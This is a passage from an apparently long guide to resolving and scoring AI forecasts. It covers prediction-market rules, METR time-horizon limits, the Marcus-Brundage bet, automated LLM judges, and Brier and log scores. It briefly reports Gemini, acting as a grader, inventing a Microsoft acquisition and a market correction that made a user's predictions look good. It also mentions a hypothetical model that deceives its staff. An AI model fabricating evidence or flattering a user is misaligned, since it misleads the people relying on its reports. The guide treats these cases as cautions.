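Polymarket and Kalshi run prediction markets, and the rules have varied from market to market. The table draws on Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?*, Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*, Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* and a comparison by DeFi Rate, a trade site.

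| Market | Style control | What decides the winner | Tie-breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Off | Score | Company's place in the alphabet |
| December 2025 | On | Score | Company's place in the alphabet |
| Polymarket, December 2026 | Off | Rank | Unrounded score, then the alphabet |
| Kalshi, December 2026 | Off | Rank | Score, then number of votes, then earlier release |

The December 2025 market, which attracted $2.4 million in trades, resolved to Google.

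The change from score to rank probably makes little difference to which model comes first. Kalshi uses Arena's upper-bound rank, which is one plus the number of models that are significantly better, so several models can share rank 1. The model with the highest score always has rank 1, because no model can be significantly better than it. The tie-break on score then puts it first, as the old rule would have.

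Under the 2025 rules, the alphabetical tie-break applied only to equal scores. It would have mattered much more directly after rank, because Anthropic would have won every tie in rank with Google, OpenAI or xAI. The displayed scores may hide small differences, but Polymarket now checks the unrounded values first, which should make alphabetical order almost irrelevant. A similar rule for individual models, in Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20*, puts "claude-opus-4-6" ahead of "claude-opus-4-6-thinking" if everything else is equal. This is arbitrary, but traders know the rule in advance, and a market has to pay somebody, whereas a forecasting contest could split the credit.

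Kalshi checks the leaderboard at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on 31 December 2026 and Polymarket at noon. If Arena updated its scores at 11, the two markets could pay out on different companies, and both would have followed their rules. DeFi Rate warns that someone who bets on opposite sides at the two operators could lose both bets. If the leaderboard is down, Polymarket waits for it to return, and if it never returns, Polymarket uses "another resolution source". The rules don't name that source, so traders would probably start arguing about it after the leaderboard had disappeared, with their bets already placed.

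### Measures that run out of range

A benchmark may be unable to settle a forecast even if it is available, unchanged and fully reported on the deadline. The simplest case is a threshold above the maximum score. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast RE-Bench averages above 1.82, roughly the highest average possible under the organisers' estimates of each task's maximum. Faulty questions also lower the highest score a model can realistically reach. Epoch AI estimates the error rate in SWE-bench Verified at 5% to 10%, so a forecast of 98% would probably have failed however good the models became.

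METR's time horizon has no maximum score, but it has a similar problem. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long each of its software tasks takes a human expert. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

The chance of success is p, the expert's time is t, and k sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is 50%.

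If a model fails many of the long tasks, its results show roughly where that crossing is. If it solves most of them, METR has to extend the curve beyond its data. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of 16-hour tasks, and the test has no tasks longer than that. Its time horizon is 32 hours if k = 2, 64 hours if k = 1, and 256 hours if k = 0.5. The tests would provide very little evidence about which value of k is right.

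This became a practical problem in early 2026. In January Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the 2025 survey, forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which contains the whole range between Cotra's two percentiles. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December, but doubted that her colleagues at METR could build tasks to measure it. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so its tasks at the time couldn't have settled a forecast of 24 hours.

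In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities were getting harder to measure. METR's update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But these tasks differ from the ones Cotra had in mind in January, and nobody can say exactly what results the old ones would have given. METR had already expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks and revised its estimates for earlier models in January 2026 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026), and in March it corrected a mistake in its analysis. A forecast that refers only to "METR's time horizon" doesn't specify which of these measurements counts.

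A harder set of tasks doesn't remove the uncertainty about the human times either. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in those times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR measured the 24 hours that Cotra forecast, the true figure could be anywhere from about 10 to 55 hours. The time it takes horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so a forecast about the doubling time would be safer to grade than one about a particular number of hours. However, equal multiples don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

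Some abilities are hard to put on this scale. Newsroom America describes one of METR's new open-ended tasks, in which models had to design evaluations of AI. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. That result is informative, but it could change with different reviewers.

A forecaster can't assume that someone will extend a benchmark in time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a METR researcher's personal post, estimates that getting two people to complete each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. It is usually better to choose a test that today's best models still often fail, and to say how the question will be settled if they stop failing before the deadline.

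### A source for the court-case example

The best way to settle whether at least two of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini invent cases in 1% or more of their briefs is to run a test specifically for this question. A test costs more than using published sources, but it measures that rate directly. Charlotin's list of court decisions counts incidents, but it can't give a rate because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers wrote without a problem. The developers may publish their own hallucination rates, but each will choose its own tasks and might publish nothing if the result is embarrassing.

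Graders also need a way to establish that a case doesn't exist. A legal database can lack an obscure decision, so failing to find a case there doesn't prove it was invented. In the example, a citation counts as invented only if graders can't find the case in either of two named legal databases or in the records of the court that supposedly decided it.

The remaining choices make a checklist for any resolution source. All the details in the right-hand column are invented.

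| Decide in advance | What can go wrong | Rule for the court-case example |
|---|---|---|
| Which version of the test counts | OSWorld's tasks changed during the year | On 1 December 2027 a law library locks a list of 1,500 new requests, so that a chatbot can refuse up to 500 and still complete 1,000 briefs, and keeps the list private until testing ends |
| Whose results count | OpenAI and Epoch AI got different scores for o3 | Only the law library's results count, and it publishes every brief |
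| When to read the source | Kalshi and Polymarket check Arena two hours apart | The chatbots write the briefs from 27 to 31 December 2027, and graders search for the cases on 31 January 2028 |
| What replaces a missing source | Polymarket's rules don't name a substitute for Arena | If the library publishes nothing by 31 March 2028, a second named library's test from the same five days counts |
| What to do about missing data | RE-Bench's result covered five of seven tasks | A missing result matters only if it could change the grade |

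To illustrate the missing-data rule, suppose Claude refuses 560 of the 1,500 requests, so it completes only 940 of the 1,000 briefs it needs. If 12 of those 940 contain invented cases, Claude has already reached the threshold of ten, and the missing 60 don't matter. If only three do, the missing briefs could still bring the total to ten, so Claude has no result. The prediction would then be true if ChatGPT and Gemini both reached the threshold, and false if both stayed below it. If only one reached it, the judge would have to annul the question.

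## Choosing who judges the outcome

The rules for the court-case example now specify three chatbots, a test and a law library, but they don't specify who the "judge" is. The judge will have to decide whether a renamed chatbot is the successor of the old one, or whether a garbled citation refers to an obscure real case. As Marcus's list for 2024 showed, two people can agree on most of the facts and still give very different grades.

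| Judge | Advantage | Typical error | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecaster | Knows what the prediction was supposed to mean | Reads unclear wording generously | An outsider grades the same list |
| A critic | Has a reason to look for mistakes | Reads unclear wording harshly | Published reasons and a right of reply |
| An agreed panel | Both sides accept it before the outcome | Is slow, or splits | Named members who first grade separately |
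| An automated system | Can grade thousands of questions cheaply | Trusts a weak source or invents one | A person checks a random sample |

### Forecasters and their critics

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, graded 108 predictions for 2009 from a book he had published in 1999. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he marked 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", or 94% in total. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that one group of volunteers grading the same book rated 42% of its statements true or weakly true, and a second group rated 30% that way.

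These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the volunteers' version split the predictions into 172 separate statements, but that seems unlikely to explain a drop from 94% to 42%. The two groups of volunteers also produced different scores, so replacing the forecaster with outside judges doesn't produce a single correct score.

*Assessing Kurzweil* gave each volunteer the statements in a different random order. This kept people who gave up early from all skipping the same part of the book. But the volunteers knew whose predictions they were grading. A stricter design would remove the names and mix in statements by other people, so that a grader who dislikes Kurzweil couldn't tell which statements were his. This works less well for forecasters with a recognisable style.

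People with money or pride at stake can also grade too early. In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a reader that image generators would soon learn to combine objects as instructed. According to Surge AI, a company that supplies human raters, he would win if by June 2025 a model produced an accurate picture for at least three of five prompts, with ten tries at each. Alexander declared victory after three months, according to the blog's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. His readers objected, and Surge's Edwin Chen had raters check the pictures. They decided that Alexander was wrong. He agreed to wait, and in 2025 the bet's official judge, the writer Gwern, confirmed that he had won.

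Surge AI's raters were strict. In a later check, one prompt asked for a red basketball, and Surge explained that most of the balls looked more orange than red. Readers can disagree only because Surge published its reasons. Strictness also made the bet harder to forecast. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would win "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction", so forecasters had to predict Chen's standards as well as the quality of the pictures. The page shows a crowd forecast of 90%, and the question resolved No.

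In Scott's bet on image composition, it wasn't clear to everyone who the judge was. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* took Chen to be the judge and raised a concern about the colour of the basketball. A 2016 bet was about whether a restaurant would regularly sell cultured meat by the end of 2021. According to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, the meanings of "restaurant" and "regularly" were still unclear near the deadline, and the matter went to an arbiter. It is much better to agree on an arbiter at the start, because near the deadline each side can usually guess which way a candidate leans.

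A forecaster can also concede too early. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI entrepreneur, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write number theory papers on its own as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Litt staked $750 against Besiroglu's $250, and he was to judge the papers' quality himself. By February 2026 he already expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*. He conceded in early August, after OpenAI announced a batch of new mathematical results. But he told the interviewer in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* that "it still has not happened, but I expect it will happen very soon".

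Litt had a strong incentive to judge himself leniently, so his concession is good evidence that he had changed his mind, but it doesn't resolve the forecast. A grader compiling a record in August 2026 should have written "conceded, event not yet observed" and checked again later.

### The Marcus-Brundage bet

A panel will decide the best-known bet about this period between a sceptic and an optimist. Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (30 December 2024) lists ten tasks. If AI systems can perform at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

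The bettors say that four tasks might be expected of ordinary adults, two need expert ability, and four would stretch the most capable people alive. They left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. The table separates the parts of each task that a judge could check from the parts that depend on taste or discretion.

| Task | What a judge can check | What is left to judgement |
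|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes | Answers about the plot, invented events | Whether it "knows when to laugh" |
| 2. Answer questions about a new novel | Answers about the plot | Readings that go beyond the literal text |
| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries | Whether reliable sources support the facts | Whether they are engaging |
| 4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Progress in the game | What counts as "the basics" |
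| 5. Write legal briefs without invented cases | Whether the cases exist | Whether a brief is "cogent" and "persuasive" |
| 6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Results of software tests | How long to search for bugs |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction books | How much people helped | Literary quality |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | How much people helped | Dramatic quality |
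| 9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Whether the result holds up | Whether it is "paradigm-shifting" |
| 10. Convert mathematical proofs into a form software can verify | Whether the software accepts them | Whether the converted theorem is the original one |

Brundage can miss only two tasks and still win. Even if AI completes the seven others, he needs a book, a screenplay or a discovery from tasks 7 to 9, which all require "little or no human involvement". The bet could therefore easily depend on literary taste, or on how much human help is too much. A commenter under the bet thought these three tasks went well beyond what artificial general intelligence should require, and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal.

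The panel could reduce the role of taste with a blind test. Experienced script readers could rank an AI screenplay alongside several recent Oscar-nominated screenplays they haven't read, with all titles and names removed. The terms don't require this, but they let the judges consult anyone and take months to decide.

The judges also have to count a task if it is technically feasible by the end of 2027 at modest cost, "say, 1 million dollars of compute + 10 person-weeks of effort", even if nobody has tried it. This is fair to Brundage, because there may be no commercial reason to build a system that writes obituaries. But the panel can't simply look for published successes. Running all ten tests at the suggested limit would cost about $10 million in computing, far more than the $22,000 bet is worth, so the judges will probably have to extrapolate from whatever companies have done.

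Another clause says the ten tasks shouldn't need "10 completely separate systems", although some tailoring is fine. The judges may consider how general the successful systems are. Two systems that each do five tasks would presumably pass, but it's unclear from the terms whether a set of eight systems would.

Marcus and Brundage have clarified that biographies and obituaries should match those in the *New York Times* for length and quality. The mathematics task became narrower after Litt criticised it and discussed it with Ernest Davis, who had framed it. The test now uses only proofs that rely on theorems and definitions already in libraries of formal mathematics, or that the system can trace back to them by reading at most N extra pages in other papers. The system must succeed on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas. This is a big improvement on "arbitrary" proofs, but N was still "TBA"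 in the published text.

The larger gap is that the panel's members are to be "determined by mutual agreement", with no rule for what happens if the two men can't agree.

### What the stakes reveal

People often treat the odds of a bet as a statement of what each side believes. Suppose Brundage cares only about the money, and let p be his probability that AI will manage eight tasks. He breaks even when

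2,000 × p = 20,000 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Marcus breaks even if his chance of winning is 2,000/22,000, or about 9%.

Each figure is only a lower limit on the bettor's confidence. Brundage should accept if he is at least 91% confident, but he might be 92% or 99.9% confident. Marcus could accept if he thought he had a 10% chance of winning, or if he was certain. A note added to the terms correctly warns readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Similarly, Litt risked $750 to win $250, which shows only that he was at least 75% confident, if he expected at least to break even.

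Even these limits are weak here, because both men have pledged to donate their sums to charity whoever wins. If Brundage wins, he still gives away $20,000, but he chooses where it goes. The bet therefore decides who picks the charity, and someone who quite likes his opponent's charity loses very little by being wrong. They say the bet is meant to contribute to public discussion, which could be worth more to either of them than the stakes.

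In an early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance and Brundage 17%, far below Brundage's 91%. At 17%, Brundage's side of the bet had an expected loss of about $16,000.

### Verdicts up to December 2026

At the start of December 2026, neither man appeared to have conceded, and no panel had announced a ruling. The available verdicts are informal. *2025 in AI predictions* listed only one task, reading comprehension, as a possible pass at the end of 2025. Marcus (2026) wrote in September, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero".

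Marcus is a party to the bet, so his count deserves the same caution as Kurzweil's. He also counted tasks that AI "has solved", while the bet is about what would be feasible with a million dollars and ten weeks of somebody's time. A panel that applied the bet's terms in September might have reached a higher number.

An argument in November 2026 suggests how the panel's discussions might go. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Mowshowitz (2026) calls the most famous problem in mathematics in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. People could disagree about whether this satisfies task 9. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing", but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work over months and noted that nobody had yet drawn new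 techniques or concepts from the 250,000-page proof.

Marcus is probably right that this result doesn't count under the bet's wording, because months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician is more than "little or no human involvement". A judge would also have to decide whether mathematics is a science and whether a proof can shift a paradigm before people have understood it. But the panel's question is whether AI could make such a discovery almost alone by the end of 2027, and the proof makes that much easier to believe.

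### Automated judges

An automated judge is attractive because grading is slow. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of one at the forecasting company FutureSearch. The system wrote 1,499 questions about events between October and December 2025, then graded them in January 2026. Three copies of an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each answer. On the 131 questions where they disagreed, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 also graded the question.

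The researchers then paid an expert forecaster to grade 100 of the questions, chosen at random, by hand, which took an average of 13 minutes each. The expert found four mistakes. The system had graded one question Yes instead of No, graded another No instead of Yes, and answered two that it should have annulled. With a standard adjustment for the small sample, (4 + 1)/(100 + 2), the estimated error rate is 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. For all 1,499 questions, that would mean between about 24 and 147 wrong grades.

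The expert annulled three of the 100 questions, which becomes an annulment rate of 3.9% after the same adjustment. Bosse and colleagues compare this favourably with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus, but their interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the true rates could be the same.

The system annulled only five questions, although about 58 needed annulling if 3.9% were faulty. All five annulments came from Claude, and the Gemini agents alone would have made none. Bosse and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's tendency to accept search snippets without checking whether the rules allowed that source. For one question about a government web page in late 2025, Gemini checked only the current page and its "last updated" date. Depending on its instructions, Claude either correctly concluded that this couldn't settle the question or found archived copies from the right period.

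These results come from general news questions about regulations, court cases, markets, wars and sport, so they don't show that AI can grade forecasts about AI failures with 95% accuracy. The system wrote 14,073 questions and kept only those that other AI agents rated as clear and very certainly resolvable by an agent. Very few public predictions about language models would pass that filter.

The agents' weaknesses matter especially for claims about failures. They had trouble with searchable databases, where a grader would look up a court case. They also struggled to confirm that something obscure had not happened, which a grader must do to judge a claim that no chatbot will do something by a certain date.

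Without a careful setup, language models acting as judges can grade forecasts against events that never happened. In *AI predictions 2025 report card*, dantaylorwatt asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to grade his 16 predictions about AI in 2025. One was that Microsoft or Amazon would buy a major AI startup. ChatGPT gave it 1 out of 10 and Claude 0, but Gemini gave it 10, citing a $9.5 billion purchase of "Synapse AI" by Microsoft that never took place. Gemini also invented a stock market correction that made another prediction look good. Overall, it gave him 8 out of 10, compared with 6 from ChatGPT and 6.8 from Claude.

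His request described the predictions as his own, which may have encouraged generous grades. That detail is easy to leave out. It also helps to require a link for every fact that decides a grade and to have a person open the links.

A second automated judge is a safeguard only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two judges are each wrong on 5% of questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.25%. Copies of one model, however, tend to share their errors. In the FutureSearch study, two Gemini agents with identical instructions disagreed with each other on 70 questions, while each disagreed on about 100 with a Gemini agent that had different instructions. Human judges can also share errors, especially if they discuss a case before grading it, so they should write down their grades separately.

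Averaging separate grades can hide disagreement between judges. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, describes a study in which eight experts independently rated 100 old technology forecasts from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average was 2 or lower. A forecast that four experts rated 1 and the other four rated 3 ("Not Yet") would therefore count as accurate, even though half the panel thought the event hadn't happened. Publishing the individual grades along with the average is safer.

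### When annulment favours one side

Annulling a question can distort a forecasting record even though nobody gains or loses points. Metaculus warns about questions that have a clear way to resolve Yes but not No, so that the only realistic outcomes are Yes and Annulled. An example is "Will an AI company secretly train a model that deceives its staff in 2027?", because a leak could prove that it happened but hardly anything could prove that it didn't.

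Suppose a forecaster gives 99% to ten questions like this, and the event happens in three of them. The judge resolves those three Yes and annuls the other seven. The forecaster's published record then shows three 99% forecasts, all correct, although the events happened only 30% of the time. Someone who honestly said 30% each time would look much worse.

Milder versions are easy to miss. In the court-case example, refusals by Claude can lead to annulment when the other two chatbots split. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 2027 could turn out in 100 equally likely ways. The prediction is true in 40 and false in 40, and the judge annuls it in 20. In 16 of those 20, Claude would have invented enough cases to make the prediction true if it had written all the briefs. A forecaster who understands this gives the prediction a 56% chance of being true in substance. But the prediction is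 true in only 40 of the 80 outcomes that the judge doesn't annul, so the forecast with the best expected score is 50%.

Refusing to annul can favour one side just as much. Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett offered an even bet that no more than one event on a list would occur by the start of 2026. One of the events, as quoted in *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, was a model scoring above 80% on every task in MMLU, a standard test of knowledge. If researchers had stopped publishing task-by-task scores, a judge who treated a missing result as "did not occur" would have helped the two sceptics, regardless of what models could do.

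The best protection is a short list of grounds for annulment, written in advance. Metaculus tries to replace a defunct source with an equivalent one before annulling a question, unless the question's rules forbid this. It also demands stronger evidence from people who complain about unclear rules only after a question has closed. This is a good policy because most of them know by then which reading would help them.

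### Judges for the court-case example

Metaculus doesn't let question authors resolve their own questions, and for especially important ones it can assign a named person or group, called a Resolution Council. The court-case forecaster can copy both ideas by adding this paragraph, in which all the details are invented:

Before the question opens, the forecaster and a named critic agree on three judges and a reserve. At the law library, two researchers separately check every suspicious citation without seeing which chatbot produced it, and a third settles disagreements. Each judge writes down a grade before discussing the case, and the majority decides. The judges publish the grade and their reasons by 30 April 2028. Either side can appeal within 30 days, but only over a factual mistake or an overlooked rule. The judges can annul the question only on the grounds listed in these rules.

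The appeal rule should also cover what a successful appeal changes. Under Metaculus' competition rules, correcting a resolution generally doesn't change prizes that Metaculus has already announced. In the court-case example, any payment could be held until the 30 days are over, but the public record should stay open to correction for as long as anyone uses it.

This is a lot of work to grade one prediction. Metaculus normally rejects any question that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, and checking the citations in 3,000 legal briefs would take much longer.

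## Scoring probabilities for yes-or-no outcomes

Once a judge has decided whether the forecast event happened, a scoring rule turns that decision and the forecaster's probability into a number. Call the stated probability of yes p, and let the outcome o be 1 for yes and 0 for no. The two usual rules are:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Log score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log score. If a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens, the Brier score is 0.04 and the log score is 0.22. If the event doesn't happen, the scores are 0.64 and 1.61.

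The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop meteorologists from "playing the system" by forecasting whatever would score well instead of what they expected. His original version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern score. Published Brier scores are directly comparable only if they use the same version.

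*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) traces the log score back at least to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Some sites leave out the minus sign, so higher scores are better.

### Why honest forecasts score best

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by stating a probability they don't believe. It is strictly proper if doing so always makes their expected score worse.

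To see that the Brier score is strictly proper, suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p. The score will be (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so the expected score is

E = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

Multiplying this out gives q − 2qp + p², which is the same as

E = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The choice of p affects only the first term, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so only the honest answer, p = q, minimizes the expected score. An honest forecaster should then expect a score equal to the second term, q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance and 0.09 for one with a 90% chance.

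The log score is also strictly proper. Its expected value is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is zero only at p = q.

Scoring by absolute error, the plain distance between p and the outcome, looks just as sensible but rewards exaggeration. The expected error is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p

The expected absolute error is a straight line in p, the probability the forecaster states. If q, the probability they believe, is above 50%, the line slopes downwards, so they minimize their expected error by claiming certainty. Someone who believes 70% expects an error of 0.42 if they say 70% and only 0.30 if they say 100%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of rolling a six with a fair die. If the score is the probability given to what happened, with higher being better, a forecaster averages 0.72 by honestly saying 17%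 but 0.80 by dishonestly saying 5%.

Counting hits treats a forecast as right if it gave more than 50% to what happened. Gneiting and Raftery classify this rule as proper but not strictly proper. Someone who believes 60% expects the same score whether they say 60% or 99%.

### Confident mistakes

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
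| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

The Brier score penalizes a terrible forecast only slightly more than a bad one. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) had given this a 2.3% chance and experts in the field had given it 8.6%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The superforecasters did 14% worse than the experts on the Brier score (0.95 against 0.84) and 54% worse on the log score (3.77 against 2.45).

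Metaculus prefers the log score because one of its main goals is to forecast consequential events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%. Some AI forecasts are in this range, such as Cotra's 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control over AI by the end of 2026. If control were lost, a forecast of 0.5% would get a Brier score of 0.99, and a forecast of 5%, ten times as high, would get 0.90. The log scores would differ more, at 5.3 and 3.0.

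The log score's drawback is that one mistake can largely determine a forecaster's average score. Giving 99.9% to something that doesn't happen adds the same penalty as ten forecasts of 50% combined. A wrong forecast of 100% makes the average penalty infinite, however good the other forecasts are. Metaculus therefore accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%.

Judges' mistakes give forecasters their own reason to avoid extreme probabilities. The automated judge that Bosse and colleagues tested recorded yes instead of no, or the reverse, on about 2% of questions. If an event is certain but the judge has a 2% chance of recording it wrongly, the best forecast is 98%. Its expected log score is 0.098, compared with 0.139 for a forecast of 99.9%.

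A grader who wants a cap should announce it before the questions open, because the cap sets the largest possible penalty. A limit of 0.1% allows a log score of 6.9, while a limit of 1% allows only 4.6. Replacing somebody's 0% with 1% after the event happens would reduce one forecaster's penalty under a rule that the others didn't know about. A cap also has the small drawback that the scoring rule is no longer strictly proper below the limit. If the grader records everything below 1% as 1%, a forecaster who believes 0.2% loses nothing by saying 0%.

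The Brier score needs no cap. It is probably the safer main score for a public list of AI forecasts with one or two human judges, because a single wrong grade can't ruin a forecaster's record. The log score is still worth publishing next to it, especially if the list contains forecasts below 5% or above 95%.

### Three forecasts about OpenAI's risk ratings

Three of the four questions about OpenAI's risk ratings in AI Digest's 2025 survey resolved Yes, and the organisers left the fourth, on persuasion, ungraded. The median forecasts score as follows:

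| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity reaches medium | 60% | Yes | 0.1600 | 0.511 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk reaches high | 30% | Yes | 0.4900 | 1.204 |
| Model autonomy reaches medium | 65% | Yes | 0.1225 | 0.431 |
| Mean | | | 0.2575 | 0.715 |
| Always saying 50% | | | 0.2500 | 0.693 |

The median forecast did slightly worse on both scores than a forecast of 50% on every question would have. Two of the three forecasts were on the right side of 50%, so counting hits would make the record look better. Epoch AI called the record on these questions "mixed", which seems fair.

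The forecasters' mean score of 0.2575 is only slightly worse than the coin flip's 0.25. If the median on the CBRN question had been 32% instead of 30%, the mean would have been 0.248, better than the coin flip. These three questions are not enough to conclude that the respondents had no insight into AI risk.

The ungraded question could have changed the result as well. The median forecast on persuasion was 40%, so its Brier score would have been 0.16 for a No and 0.36 for a Yes:

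- If no: (0.7725 + 0.16) / 4 = 0.233
- If yes: (0.7725 + 0.36) / 4 = 0.283

Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcome, so whether the median forecast beat that on all four questions depends on a rating that OpenAI stopped giving. The decision to grade the CBRN question mattered even more. If the organisers had annulled it, as they planned to in May 2025, the mean over the other two questions would have been 0.141.

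### Baselines and skill

A Brier score of 0.2 might be excellent on hard questions and poor on easy ones. A skill score measures the improvement over a baseline forecast:

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's mean score / baseline's mean score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 100%, one who matches the baseline has 0%, and one who does worse than the baseline has a negative skill. On the three risk questions, the median's skill was −3% against a baseline forecast of 50%.

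In an early example from Brier's paper, ten forecasts of rain had an average score of 0.095 on the modern scale, and it rained three times. A forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another would have done best by saying 30% every time, which scores 0.21. Relative to that baseline, the ten forecasts had a skill of about 55%. Nobody could have known in advance that it would rain three times, so Brier also tried a constant 20%, as if from past weather records, which scored 0.22.

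The choice of baseline can greatly change a skill score. On the questions that Bosse and colleagues generated automatically, Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.179. Against a constant forecast of 50%, their skill scores were 46% and 28%. But only about 29% of the questions resolved Yes, close to the historical rate on Metaculus. Someone who knew that historical rate and forecast 30% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.207. Against this better baseline, Gemini 3 Pro's skill score falls to 35% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to 13%.

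Predicting no change is often a strong baseline too. The 2022 tournament had 38 resolved questions by the time the Forecasting Research Institute analysed it, covering energy and weapons as well as AI. Individual forecasters failed to beat a "no-change" algorithm, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. But no change would have been a very poor baseline for OpenAI's risk ratings. A forecaster who gave each rise a 10% chance would have scored 0.81, and the survey's median would have had a skill of 68% against that baseline. The same three forecasts can look useless or very good depending on the baseline, so a grader should choose it before seeing the outcomes.

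Dividing by the baseline's score can also reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. Suppose a contest has a single question and a baseline of 10%, and a forecaster believes the true probability is 30%. The baseline's Brier score will be 0.81 if the event happens but only 0.01 if it doesn't, so the division magnifies errors far more when the event doesn't happen. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the forecaster's expected skill score is about −5.5 for reporting 30% and +0.63 for reporting 0.5%.

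For the Brier score, the benefit of such hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, provided the grader averages all the scores before dividing. Subtracting the two scores avoids the problem altogether, because nothing the forecaster says can change the baseline's score. Metaculus does this with its Baseline score:

Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂(probability given to what happened))

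The log score can be measured relative to a forecast of 50%, and higher is better. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and a perfect forecast scores 100. A forecaster who believes 80% and says so scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't, for an expected score of +28. Saying 99% instead would score +99 if the event happened and −564 if it didn't, for an expected score of −34.

### Comparing forecasters

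Two forecasters' average scores are directly comparable only if both answered the same questions. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts forecasting within their own fields had nearly identical accuracy overall. But on the four AI results that the Forecasting Research Institute highlighted, the experts gave what happened an average probability of 24.6%, while the superforecasters gave it 9.7%. Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, these probabilities give mean Brier scores of 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. A reader who saw only these four questions would think the experts were much better forecasters.

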